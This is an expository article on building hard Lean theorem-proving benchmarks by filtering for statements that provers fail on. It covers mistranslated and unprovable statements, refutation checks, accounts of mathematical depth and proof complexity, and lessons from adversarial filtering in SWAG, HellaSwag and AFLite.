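Careful reading catches only some of these errors. Three experts compared each of the 200 Lean statements with the original problem and, by majority vote, accepted 157 as faithful. GeoProver refuted 22 of those. The experts had overlooked degenerate cases, in which points coincide or a figure collapses, probably because readers picture the intended diagram.

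Problem 2 of the 2007 IMO asks for a proof that, in a parallelogram ABCD, a certain line through A and a point F bisects the angle at A. The Lean version expresses "parallelogram" by requiring each pair of opposite sides to be parallel. GeoProver found a counterexample with B and C both at (1, 0), D at (0, 0), A at (1/5, 0) and F at (1/2, 0). These points all lie on one line, and Lean's condition counts the side BC as parallel to anything because its length is zero. From A, the points D and F lie in opposite directions, so the angle DAF is 180 degrees. B lies in the same direction as F, so the angle FAB is zero and the line does not bisect the angle at A. After the experts added the hypothesis that A, B and D do not lie on one line, GeoProver proved the statement.

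Of the 43 older IMO problems in the set, GeoProver proved 29 as written and refuted the other 14. After experts corrected those 14 statements, it proved them all. Judged only by failed proofs, the 14 would have ranked among the hardest problems, although they failed only because they were false as written.

Euclidean geometry is probably an extreme case. Textbook problems leave many conditions to the diagram, which makes f large, and a counterexample in the plane is just a list of coordinates. Refuting a false statement about arbitrary topological spaces takes more work, because the prover has to construct a space.

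### Which defects a failure filter keeps

People and language models have introduced similar errors into the standard test sets. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F, covering 13 published versions and about 10,000 problems in total. They distinguish faults in the translation into Lean, loopholes in how an evaluation accepts proofs, and decay, as when a new release of Lean or Mathlib breaks an old file or changes its meaning. Translation faults include missing hypotheses, dropped parts of a question, wrong number types, and Lean conventions that the translator forgot.

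Under one of those conventions, subtraction in Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 2 − 3 is 0. Problem 5164 in the FormalMath benchmark defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The original problem is to determine how the two sets are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1 (from b = 2), 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M contains the same numbers except 1, so it is a proper subset of N.

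The Lean version is the same claim written in natural numbers. When b is 1, 2 or 3, 4b is larger than b², so Lean computes the difference as 0 and the whole expression as 5. The value is also 5 for b = 4, then 10, 17 and so on. So in Lean, N contains neither 1 nor 2, but M still contains 2. This makes the formal statement false, though the opposite inclusion is true.

Some translation faults make a problem easy instead of impossible. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, another of the five, assumed that a repeating word had no period shorter than N. It did not exclude zero, and in Lean every word has period zero. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the theorem had a trivial proof. A failure filter would have discarded this problem and kept the one about M and N. In general, the filter discards defective statements that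 have become easy and keeps the harmful ones, which have become impossible.

A missing hypothesis can make a problem easier or harder, or do no harm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group missing hypotheses with the omissions that typically make a problem easier, but a theorem with fewer hypotheses claims more, so it is harder to prove if it is still true. In one of their examples, the omission seems harmless. The Lean version of a linear algebra textbook exercise omits the condition that the space V is finite-dimensional, which they say the theorem needs. The exercise asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of a linear map only in zero and that the map sends onto its whole range. Any complement of the null space satisfies both conditions, and with the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, every subspace has a complement in any dimension, so the statement is true as it stands. An auditor's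 label of "missing hypothesis" therefore does not necessarily mean that a statement is unprovable, and this includes the 25 such labels in the MathlibLemma audit.

The audit relied largely on programs that search Lean files for known hazards. They raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate of a fault. The 398 can't be used directly as an error rate, because half of them (199) are cases in one benchmark where a file declares an axiom that a prover could simply cite. Only 79 are counterexamples, and several of the 13 versions are copies of the same benchmark. In the full FormalMath set, the programs found counterexamples to 55 of 5,560 statements, or 1%. This is a lower limit, because they find only falsehoods that specific values expose.

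Ammanamanchi and colleagues also measured how such faults affect scores. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had both scored zero on 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable as written. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover two. Correcting ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, instead lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested, because many of the original translations were weaker than the textbook problems. The effects of unprovable and weakened statements can partly cancel in an ordinary benchmark, but not in a filtered pool, because filtering has already removed the problems that were too easy.

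SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, has had a similar problem with the automatic tests that mark solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This means at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. OpenAI did not audit a comparison group of tasks that models usually solve, so the audit does not show how much more common flaws are among the failures. In Lean, no comparison group is needed for unprovability, because every solved statement has a proof and any unprovable statements must therefore be among the unsolved. Benchmarks in ordinary language lack this certainty, because annotators may disagree even about the correct answers.

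### Removing the false statements

The most reliable way to remove a false statement is to prove its negation. For example, the negation of "every x with property P has property Q" is "some x has P and lacks Q." The builder can give both versions to the same provers. Lean's kernel checks any proof they find, so a refutation, unlike a judge's opinion, cannot remove a true statement by mistake.

How much this helps depends on how many false statements the provers miss. If a share s of the unprovable statements survives the attempt at refutation, the unprovable share of the survivors becomes

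fs / (fs + (1 − f)q)

When s equals q, this is f, so provers that are as good at refuting false statements as at proving true ones leave a pool with the same proportion of unprovable statements as the generator's output. With f = 10% and q = 2%, refuting 80% of the false statements still leaves a pool that is 53% unprovable. The provers would have to refute 98% to bring that down to 10%. A builder who spends a large budget on proofs and a small one on refutations will fall well short of 98%.

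Refuted statements often need only one more hypothesis, which an expert or a language model can add. The repaired statement then has to go through the filter again because the same prover may now solve it, as happened with all 14 IMO problems.

Searching directly for counterexamples takes less computation than asking for a formal refutation. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has had tools for this for years. Its Nitpick tool translates a statement into a large logic problem and looks for a finite structure in which the statement fails, while Quickcheck tries random values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe early work on connecting Lean to a similar tool, but note that Lean's richer type system makes this difficult. Even so, trying zero, the empty set or two equal points takes almost no computation, and missing hypotheses often show up at these values. Such a search would have found the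 flaw in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero, but it would miss a flaw whose counterexample is a random variable without an expected value.

Language models can also check the statements for errors. In *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote Lean versions of 398 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. For the first check, a separate model call translated the Lean code back into English without seeing the original, and a jury compared the two texts. For the second, a jury read the Lean code and looked for degenerate encodings, such as hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, trivial solutions, or special values that Mathlib assigns to expressions with no real meaning. Each jury had three votes from GPT-5.5 and three from Claude Opus 4.8, and a statement needed at least two votes from each model on both checks. After up to five rounds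 of revision, 221 statements passed.

Yang and colleagues call these statements provisional because no expert has validated them, so nobody knows how many errors the juries missed. The first check also needs an original to compare with, and a purely machine-written statement has none. A generator could first write an English version to serve as the original, but that version might be false. Part of the second check looks for trivially true encodings, which a failure filter removes anyway.

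Model judges also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, most of which had known faults. It found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Its warnings are useful for deciding which problems a person should check first, but are a poor basis for automatic deletion. A person's approval doesn't prove that a statement is correct either, since the experts passed 22 false geometry statements.

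Another approach is to generate problems from theorems that Lean has already checked. The generator combines or transforms these theorems by valid steps and publishes only the conclusion, so every problem has a proof and f is zero. The disadvantage is that the generator's steps limit which problems it can produce. A prover can fail on a problem because it was built from a long chain of routine steps, even though the result may be shallow.

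A builder can get the same guarantee by using a stronger prover to prove statements that a weaker one could not. In the geometry experiment, GeoProver with GPT-5.6-Sol proved at least 78 statements that it had failed to prove with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so those statements are true. They would make a sound test for provers about as strong as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro version, but would be of little use for testing stronger ones, because the GPT-5.6-Sol version has already proved them.

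### What stays undecided

In the geometry experiment, the provers could neither prove nor refute 10 of the 200 statements, so between 45 and 55 of the 200 are unprovable. An undecided statement may have a proof or refutation that takes longer to find than the time limit allows, and the limit can be quite arbitrary. GeoProver needed two hours and six minutes for one IMO problem, so the standard two-hour limit would have left that problem undecided.

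A few statements may have neither a proof nor a refutation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms leaves some statements undecided if it can express basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Mathematicians call such statements independent of the axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. It takes one line to write with Mathlib's definitions, and it passes the type check. Neither the usual axioms of set theory nor Lean's somewhat stronger ones can prove or refute it.

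Independent statements are probably rare among generated lemmas about matrices or integrals, and none of the audits above reports one. They are more likely when the seed files deal with infinite cardinals or general topology, where a small change to a theorem can produce a question that depends on the axioms. Refutation attempts, counterexample searches and more computing time will not move them out of the undecided group, but a mathematician may recognise one or be able to show its independence by a separate argument about the axioms.

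## Which kinds of hardness are mathematically deep

Once the builder of a problem set has disproved and removed false statements, and rerun the provers to catch problems they had failed by chance, most of the remaining problems are true and hard for those provers. They may still be shallow, but that is difficult to judge because mathematicians disagree about what makes a theorem deep.

### Accounts of depth

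In *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem*, Arana (2014) found more than a hundred articles in the *Annals of Mathematics* since the 1920s that use the word "deep", but no single account of what it means. The essay, part of a 2015 special issue of *Philosophia Mathematica* on depth, examines Szemerédi's theorem, which mathematicians widely call deep. The theorem concerns evenly spaced numbers, such as 101, 1103, 2105, 3107 and 4109. If N is large enough, any choice of 0.1% of the numbers from 1 to N must include 23 that are evenly spaced. The same is true for any other length and any other percentage above zero.

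On the simplest account of mathematical depth, a theorem is deep if talented mathematicians proved it. Szemerédi's theorem would qualify, since at least four Fields Medalists contributed to the work on it. Arana objects that talented mathematicians also prove minor results, which this account would have to call deep. A failure filter has a similar problem, because it selects statements that provers failed on, and even strong provers can fail on minor results.

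The number theorist Daniel Shanks instead called a theorem deep if its proof takes a great deal of work, either because it is long, complicated or difficult, or because it draws on branches of mathematics that seem unrelated to the theorem. Szemerédi's original proof was so involved that he supplied a flow chart. But a proof can draw on a seemingly unrelated branch without being difficult. Hillel Furstenberg used topology to prove that there are infinitely many primes while he was still an undergraduate, and other undergraduates can follow the proof.

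A theorem can also have several proofs, and later ones may need less machinery. G. H. Hardy called the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, deep because its proof used powerful methods from the theory of functions. Davis (2015) points out in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg proved it without those methods. Mathematicians also keep finding new proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. The proof in *A Simple Combinatorial Proof of Szemerédi's Theorem via Three Levels of Infinities* (Jin, 2023) takes 27 pages.

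Two other contributors to the special issue looked for a more exact measure. Alasdair Urquhart considered how tall and bushy the tree of a proof's steps is, and John Stillwell asked whether logic could rank theorems by depth. Reverse mathematics already provides one such ranking. It determines which axioms a theorem needs by deriving those axioms from the theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reverse Mathematics*, 2024). This ranking gives odd results as a measure of depth. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, is standard in a first course in analysis, yet it needs stronger axioms than Timothy Gowers's proof of Szemerédi's theorem appears to need.

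A theorem might also be deep because of what it leads to. Ben Green and Terence Tao used Szemerédi's theorem to prove that the primes contain evenly spaced runs of every length. Arana worries that this account makes depth depend on what interests people at the time. Nineteenth-century textbooks were full of results about conic sections, which algebraic geometry has since absorbed. The account is also hard to apply to generated problems, because a lemma that a language model has just written has not led to anything yet.

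On another view, a theorem is deep if its conclusion is far more orderly than its assumptions. Szemerédi's theorem is an example, since it finds order in sets that may be almost arbitrary. Arana tests this view on two theorems about elliptic curves, which are a kind of cubic curve, and modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Andrew Wiles's work led to the first, that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients comes from a modular form. The second, the Eichler–Shimura theorem, goes roughly in the opposite direction. Both are surely deep, but on this view at most one of them can be.

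Marc Lange, in *Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015), argues that one proof of a theorem can be deeper than another because it better explains why the theorem holds. An example he uses elsewhere shows the difference. If you type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad and then the same digits backwards, as in 123321, the resulting number is divisible by 37. Dividing each of the sixteen possible numbers by 37 proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. Another proof uses the fact that three digits in a line always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d, so the number equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 33 × 37. Lean's kernel accepts both proofs and does not rank them by depth.

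People also disagree about which proofs explain best. One old view is that the best explanations stay within the theorem's own subject. *Szemerédi's theorem* (2023) argues instead that explanatory proofs tend to draw on other subjects. Its example is a proof by Furstenberg that uses ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods.

More recent work combines several criteria. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) uses influence, fruitfulness and unity, while *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) uses difficulty, originality, fruitfulness, unity and explanatory power. The 2026 paper also cites the conclusion that there are several kinds of depth and that a theorem often has some without the others, which seems right. Nearly all of these criteria apply to a proof, to a theorem's consequences or to its place in the rest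 of mathematics. A problem kept because provers fail it has no known proof and no known consequences, so there is little to apply them to.

### An obvious theorem with enormous proofs

The pigeonhole principle states that if n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, at least two share a hole. Even without a definition of depth, this is clearly not deep, but it is extremely hard to prove with one of the standard methods of automatic proof.

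The method, resolution, works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. To prove a statement, a resolution prover assumes the statement is false and derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction. Its single rule takes two clauses, one containing an alternative and the other containing its negation, removes that pair, and joins what is left. For example, it derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R".

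In an example with pigeons A, B and C and holes 1 and 2, A1 means that pigeon A is in hole 1. The prover assumes that no two pigeons share a hole. Three clauses, one per pigeon, put each pigeon in a hole ("A1 or A2" and so on), and six forbid sharing ("not A1 or not B1" and so on).

| Step | Clauses used | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A1 or A2" and "not A1 or not B1" | A2 or not B1 |
| 2 | Step 1 and "not A2 or not C2" | not B1 or not C2 |
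| 3 | Step 2 and "C1 or C2" | not B1 or C1 |
| 4 | Step 3 and "not B1 or not C1" | not B1 |

So B is not in hole 1. The same four steps with the holes swapped show that B is not in hole 2 either. Two more steps combine these results with "B1 or B2" to reach the contradiction, for a total of ten steps.

In *The intractability of resolution* (1985), Armin Haken proved that the number of steps in every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. A short clause cannot express that there are more pigeons than holes, so the prover has to rule out arrangements bit by bit.

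Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the prover can avoid this trouble if it may also introduce abbreviations. With pigeons A, B and C and holes 1 and 2, his proof removes pigeon C and hole 2. If A or B was in hole 2, it moves to the hole C left. The abbreviation for A's new position is "A1, or both A2 and C1", and B's is defined the same way. Two pigeons are now in one hole, but no pigeons shared a hole before the move, so none can share one after it, which is a contradiction. With n + 1 pigeons and n holes, the same move leaves n pigeons and n − 1 holes, and the prover repeats it until two pigeons and one hole remain. The full proof takes roughly n⁴ steps.

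The ordinary rules of textbook logic have a similar dividing line. Soltys and Urquhart (2004), in *Matrix identities and the pigeonhole principle*, recall that proofs of the principle must grow exponentially if formulas can nest "and" inside "or" only to a fixed depth. In 1987, Samuel Buss found proofs of manageable size without that limit.

Haken's theorem is serious mathematics, but it is a theorem about resolution. In Lean, the pigeonhole principle is a library lemma that can be cited in one line. A panel of only resolution provers would still fail on a 1,000-hole version written out in clauses, and the builder would list it among the hardest statements in the pool. In the earlier model, the panel's agreement would look like common difficulty D, although it would come from the provers' shared method.

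In reply to Davis's message, Chow (2015) suggested defining depth relative to a prover with tight limits on time and memory but a strong ability to abbreviate. A theorem is deep for such a prover if it cannot find a proof within those limits, and if every proof it could check relies heavily on abbreviations. Chow admits that he doesn't see how to make this precise. A failure filter tests only the first condition. Adding the second would not be enough, since the clause version of the pigeonhole principle would then be deep for any prover that failed to discover Cook's trick. Chow could accept that, because his notion is relative to a prover, but it isn't what a mathematician would mean by "deep".

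### Statements that may be true for no reason

For some statements, a better method may not help. In *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013), John Conway discusses a rule for turning one whole number into another. The rule multiplies an even number by 3/2, and it multiplies an odd number by 3/4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Starting from 4, it gives 6, 9, 7, 5 and then 4 again. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34, 51 and so on, and nobody has seen it return to 8.

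The sequence starting at 8 very probably never returns to 8. If even and odd numbers turn up about equally often, two steps multiply the number by about 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8 on average. The sequence therefore drifts upwards, and the higher it gets, the less likely it is to come back. This argument treats the sequence as if it were random, so it is not a proof. Conway saw no reason why a proof should exist. Decades earlier, he had shown that rules of this general kind can imitate any computer program, so no single method can settle all such questions. He thought a claim like the one about 8 might be true only by coincidence, and that no accepted axioms would decide it.

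Stating the claim takes a line or two of Lean, and a generator could easily produce something similar. If Conway is right, every prover will always fail to prove it, even though there is no idea behind it to discover.

But his argument applies equally to a statement that has no reason behind it and to one whose reason nobody has found. A similar estimate had suggested that Fermat's equation has few solutions, if any, for exponents above 3. Wiles later found a reason, and his proof is a standard example of depth.

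### How an easy statement defeats a prover

Most machine-written lemmas are probably more ordinary than Conway's example. Provers can fail for several dull reasons even when a statement has an easy proof.

A prover may fail because the library lacks a fact that the proof needs. Morrison notes in *Szemerédi's theorem*, an entry in a list of formalisation problems, that Mathlib has the theorem for three evenly spaced numbers but not in general, and that no major proof assistant had the full version as of 2026. The theorem implies, for example, that every set of whole numbers with positive density contains two non-overlapping, evenly spaced runs of ten numbers. A mathematician can prove this by taking a run of twenty from Szemerédi's theorem and cutting it in half, but a Lean prover first has to prove a large part of the theorem itself.

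Other failures come from bookkeeping that people skip. Lean treats the natural number 5 and the real number 5 as different objects, and a proof has to convert between them. The order of subtracting 1 from a natural number n and converting to a real number matters when n = 0, because natural-number subtraction stops at 0 while real subtraction gives −1. The library lemma for swapping the two steps therefore requires a proof that n is at least 1. A three-line argument on paper can need dozens of these side proofs, and Lean rejects the whole proof if one is missing.

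Unfamiliar definitions can hide how simple a statement is. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about "Dedekind algebras". Such an algebra has a starting element o and a map s, and it is the smallest set that contains o and is closed under s. (The definition has two more conditions, which the problem doesn't need.) The task is to show that if a property holds for o, and passes from every n to s(n), then it holds for every element. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the elements with the property form a set that contains o and is closed under s, so they include everything. The language model DeepSeek-R1 proved it in a few lines, but a prover that never unfolds the definition lacks the facts the proof needs.

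Some statements need only a long calculation. One example is the claim that Conway's sequence does not return to 8 within the first million steps. Running the rule settles it, but the numbers will have more than 25,000 digits by the end if the upward drift continues. A checked proof has to account for every step, so whether a prover finishes depends on its time limit.

A statement can also be a long list of easy claims joined by "and". If a prover gets each of 50 parts right 95% of the time, independently, it proves the whole statement in only 7.7% of attempts (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). A filter that keeps statements the prover fails in all eight attempts would then keep this one 53% of the time. A prover that saved the parts it had already proved and retried only the others would prove it easily.

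### Knowing the right theorem and proving it in Lean

MathAdv gives some idea of how often such failures occur. Yuan and colleagues took 321 undergraduate and graduate mathematics problems in 13 subjects and wrote Lean versions where Mathlib had the necessary definitions. (They report 298 Lean versions in the text, but the results tables use a total of 320.) For 293 problems, they added a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea is most useful for the proof. For 81, they added a version in ordinary mathematical language that asks only for the final answer.

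With 32 attempts per problem, GPT-5.4 proved 11% of the Lean statements. It picked the right theorem or idea on 83% of the multiple-choice questions and answered 64% of the direct questions correctly. The best prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, proved 22% of the Lean statements. No system proved any of the topology statements, although GPT-5.4 chose the right idea on 86% of the topology questions.

That gap overstates how much of the difficulty comes from Lean, because recognising the right theorem in a short list is far easier than building a proof around it, and computing an answer is often easier than justifying it. The topology result could also have a more mundane explanation, such as thin library coverage or errors in the formal statements that two experts might both have missed. Still, most of these problems are textbook exercises, and a model that identifies the key theorem four times out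 of five is unlikely to lack the main idea in most of them.

The failed proofs support this. In one exercise, x is an element of a cyclic group with 15 elements, and exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal. The task is to show that x¹³ has order 3, meaning that its third power is the first to equal 1. The order of x has to divide 15. If x³ = x⁵, then x² = 1, which forces x = 1 and makes all three powers equal, contradicting the assumption. The case x⁵ = x⁹ fails in the same way. That leaves x³ = x⁹, so x⁶ = 1 and the order of x divides both 6 and 15. Since x ≠ 1, its order is 3. Then x¹² = 1, so x¹³ = x and also has order 3.

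In one attempt, GPT-5.4 had the right plan, which was to prove x³ = 1 and replace x¹³ by x. But in the case x³ = x⁵ it inferred x³ = 1, where only x² = 1 follows. In another proof it reached the last step, where the order of x divides 3 and is not 1, but called `omega`, a linear arithmetic tactic that could not use the divisibility fact. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 got stuck in a loop, repeatedly swapping the two sides of an equation. Yuan and colleagues also found models citing library lemmas that do not exist.

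Giving the model tools removes some of this difficulty. When GPT-5.4 received Lean's error messages and could revise its proofs, its score rose from 9% to 14% for the same number of attempts. Inside Codex, an agent that can search the library and inspect files, the same model proved 21 problems that it had failed without those tools. Most of the successful agent proofs were short and direct, and only seven of Codex's proofs built a chain of three or more intermediate results. Some of the 21 may be luck, and the rest were problems whose difficulty lay in finding the right lemma or a workable way to write the proof.

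Yuan and colleagues also tried supplying the idea by giving four models the answer to the multiple-choice question as a hint. The hint helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but considerably hurt two older versions of Goedel-Prover. If the Goedel models had failed because they lacked the idea, the hint should not have made them worse.

Finally, experts rewrote 30 problems so that they looked different but needed the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals but failed their rewritten versions, and the reverse never happened. For six other systems, the corresponding counts were four and two, which could easily be chance, and several of these systems share a base model. Some rewrites may also add work. In one original, the prover must show that all weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, while in the new version it must show that the triangle is the smallest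 convex set containing the points. To get from one to the other, a prover has to find an extra lemma, easy for a person, that the smallest convex set consists of the weighted averages.

All these results come from systems that are fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to frontier systems but a fair guide to filter provers, which are usually cheap models. Attempts were also short, with a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) where a token limit applied, and ten minutes per problem for Codex.

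### Measurable stand-ins for depth

Someone building a problem set can't ask a philosopher how deep each of thousands of statements is, so any measure of depth must be possible to compute or collect in bulk.

Once a statement has been proved, the length of its shortest known proof is easy to record, but this measure makes long calculations look deep and can change when the library gains a lemma. A short proof may also depend on advanced theory. Tao, in *A Quantitative Ergodic Theory Proof of Szemerédi's Theorem*, observes that of four proofs of that theorem, the ergodic one is arguably the shortest but the least elementary. The length of the shortest possible proof would be a more stable measure, but Urban (2015), replying to Chow, warns that it leads to notions like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no general method can compute.

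Counting the new lemmas or definitions that a proof needs comes closer to counting ideas, but one idea can produce many of them. Cook's proof of the pigeonhole principle for 100 holes defines 333,300 abbreviations, all by the same trick. A count would also give a lemma about converting number types the same weight as one that opens up a new subject.

Measuring a statement's fruitfulness by its reuse in the library favours trivial facts such as a + b = b + a, which proofs cite constantly. Fermat's Last Theorem would score close to zero because hardly anything follows from it directly, even though the methods behind its proof transformed number theory. A new statement has no uses yet, so this measure would only become informative years after the test.

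Experts could read and rate the statements. They would catch some flaws that no formula can, such as a claim that only combines two known facts in an odd way. But they would have to guess how a proof might go, and their standards differ. Yuan and colleagues chose not to label their problems as undergraduate or graduate level because the distinction depends on the university. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* points out that even mathematicians who agree that a result is deep often disagree sharply about why. Ratings would be most useful if several experts judged each statement independently and the builder published how far they agreed.

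The easiest way to estimate how hard a statement is to prove is to ask a language model. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) did this for statements about software. It started from tests that programmers had written for Python code. Each test checks a general rule on random inputs, such as the rule that sorting a list only rearranges its items. Language models turned 2,623 of these tests into 9,415 Lean problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then predicted whether an agent could complete each problem, and labelled 62% hard and 38% easy.

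Three stronger models tried 100 problems from each group. On average they solved 70% of those labelled easy and 49% of those labelled hard. The label therefore predicts success only weakly. At these rates, and with the full set's mix of labels, it would correctly predict whether a model solves a problem about 58% of the time, compared with 57% for calling every problem easy. Dougherty and colleagues report a higher figure, about 70%, from comparing the labels with the results of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

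Even a perfect prediction would only identify which problems models fail on, which the failure filter already records. Here the prediction may partly reflect length, because the hard problems tend to be longer. A problem contains eight theorems on average, and although a model can earn partial credit, the problem counts as solved only if the model settles all of them. A model that settles each theorem 90% of the time, independently, would solve a problem of eight only 43% of the time. Dougherty and colleagues did not measure how human experts perform, so we cannot compare the labels with the effort a skilled person would need.

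### Routine formal work as a skill

Arguably, a test needn't be deep to be worth having. Most theorems about ordinary software are shallow, but people who rely on the software still need them proved. Dougherty and colleagues took their problems from properties that working programmers cared enough about to test. Mathematicians who formalise a paper also spend much of their time on side conditions and missing lemmas. A model that can name the right theorem but can't write a proof that Lean accepts is of limited use to them, and a test in ordinary language wouldn't reveal that weakness.

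This is a good argument for testing routine work, but a weaker one for collecting the test with a failure filter. Some weaknesses that a filter picks up, such as trouble with type conversions, matter to users, but others are quirks of one model. If a statement survived only because the filter prover kept swapping the sides of an equation, the next prover can solve it just by not swapping them, and its higher score doesn't measure its skill. A builder who wants to measure routine work would do better to sample it from real projects, so that each kind of obstacle appears as often as it does in practice.

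## What natural-language benchmarks learned from filtering against models

Researchers who test language models on ordinary English have filtered questions against models since at least 2018. They call this adversarial filtering, and the model used as the filter is the adversary. Researchers have since tested stronger models on many of these benchmarks and rechecked the questions, so there is a record of how well the filtered sets worked as benchmarks.

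### SWAG, HellaSwag and the style of the generator

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is a common-sense test of 113,000 questions built from video captions. Each question gives one sentence and the start of the next, and the test-taker picks the most likely of four endings. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one of the wrong endings is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

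The right endings came from the captions, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Machine-written text has its own style, so a model might find the right ending just by recognising which one a person wrote. To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 wrong endings for each question and searched for ones that looked real. In each round, they trained four simple models on a random 80% of the questions and tested them together on the other 20%. The models used only features of style, such as an ending's length and its common words. When the models easily rejected a wrong ending, the researchers replaced it with one the models rated as more realistic. After many rounds, the models' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to little better than guessing, and crowd workers then checked the questions.

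The best model Zellers and colleagues tested on the finished set scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people. A model given only the four endings, without the sentence before them, still scored about 43%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle clues probably remained, because their filter had checked only style.

Google's language model BERT, released later the same year, soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how by training and testing BERT on versions of SWAG with information removed:

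| What BERT saw | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| The context and the four endings | 86.7% |
| The endings only | 74.8% |
| The endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

Even with no context and scrambled words, BERT did slightly better than the best earlier model had done with the context and word order intact. It must have been picking up differences in word choice between people and the generator.

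Zellers and colleagues then reran the filter on the old generator's endings, with BERT as the adversary. The stronger filter couldn't make up for the weak generator, whose endings were so easy to recognise that BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. When a newer model, GPT, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the adversary, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People scored 95.6% on the resulting 70,000 questions, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. Every other model tested scored lower than BERT-Large, even though the filter had targeted BERT. In this case at least, filtering against the strongest model also produced a test that was hard for weaker ones.

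It is less clear how well such a test holds up against stronger models. Zellers and colleagues tested this by filtering the WikiHow questions against BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters as BERT-Large. BERT-Large then scored 63%, compared with about 41% on questions filtered against BERT-Large itself. It still scored well below people, but much of the difficulty had depended on which model was used for filtering.

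The filter also damaged some of the questions. On the video-caption part, BERT-Large scored 25.5% just after filtering, and people scored only 60%. Many of the machine-written endings that BERT had misclassified were reasonable, so the answer marked correct was no better than the others. Zellers and colleagues had workers rate the endings, replaced the realistic ones over several rounds, and kept the questions on which workers agreed most. People's accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT-Large's roughly doubled, to 51.7% on the final test. Longer training may explain part of BERT's gain, but some of the apparent difficulty had come from bad questions.

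### AFLite, step by step

SWAG's method needs machine-written wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which works on questions people have already written.

WinoGrande has about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems modeled on the older Winograd Schema Challenge. In a typical problem, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because the blank is too large, and the solver must choose whether the blank is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" reverses the answer. The problems came in pairs like this so that a model relying on loose word associations would tend to get one of the two wrong.

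Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe AFLite in detail and apply it to other datasets. One of these is SNLI, which has about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI the method works like this:

1. Train a language model, RoBERTa, on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item inside the model.
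2. Choose 50,000 of these items at random and train a linear classifier to predict their labels from their embeddings. A linear classifier is weak, because it can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Test it on all the other items.
3. Do this 64 times with different random splits. An item's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifier predicted the right label.
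4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
5. Start again from step 2 with the remaining items, and stop when fewer than 10,000 items score 0.75 or more.

In the first round, a typical item is in the test portion of about 58 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers label it correctly 52 times, its score is 0.90 and it is a candidate for removal.

The argument for AFLite is that an item probably contains a shortcut if a weak classifier can predict its label from patterns in other items. SNLI had shortcuts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so couldn't compare the two, was right 72.0% of the time. After filtering, accuracy fell to 48.5%.

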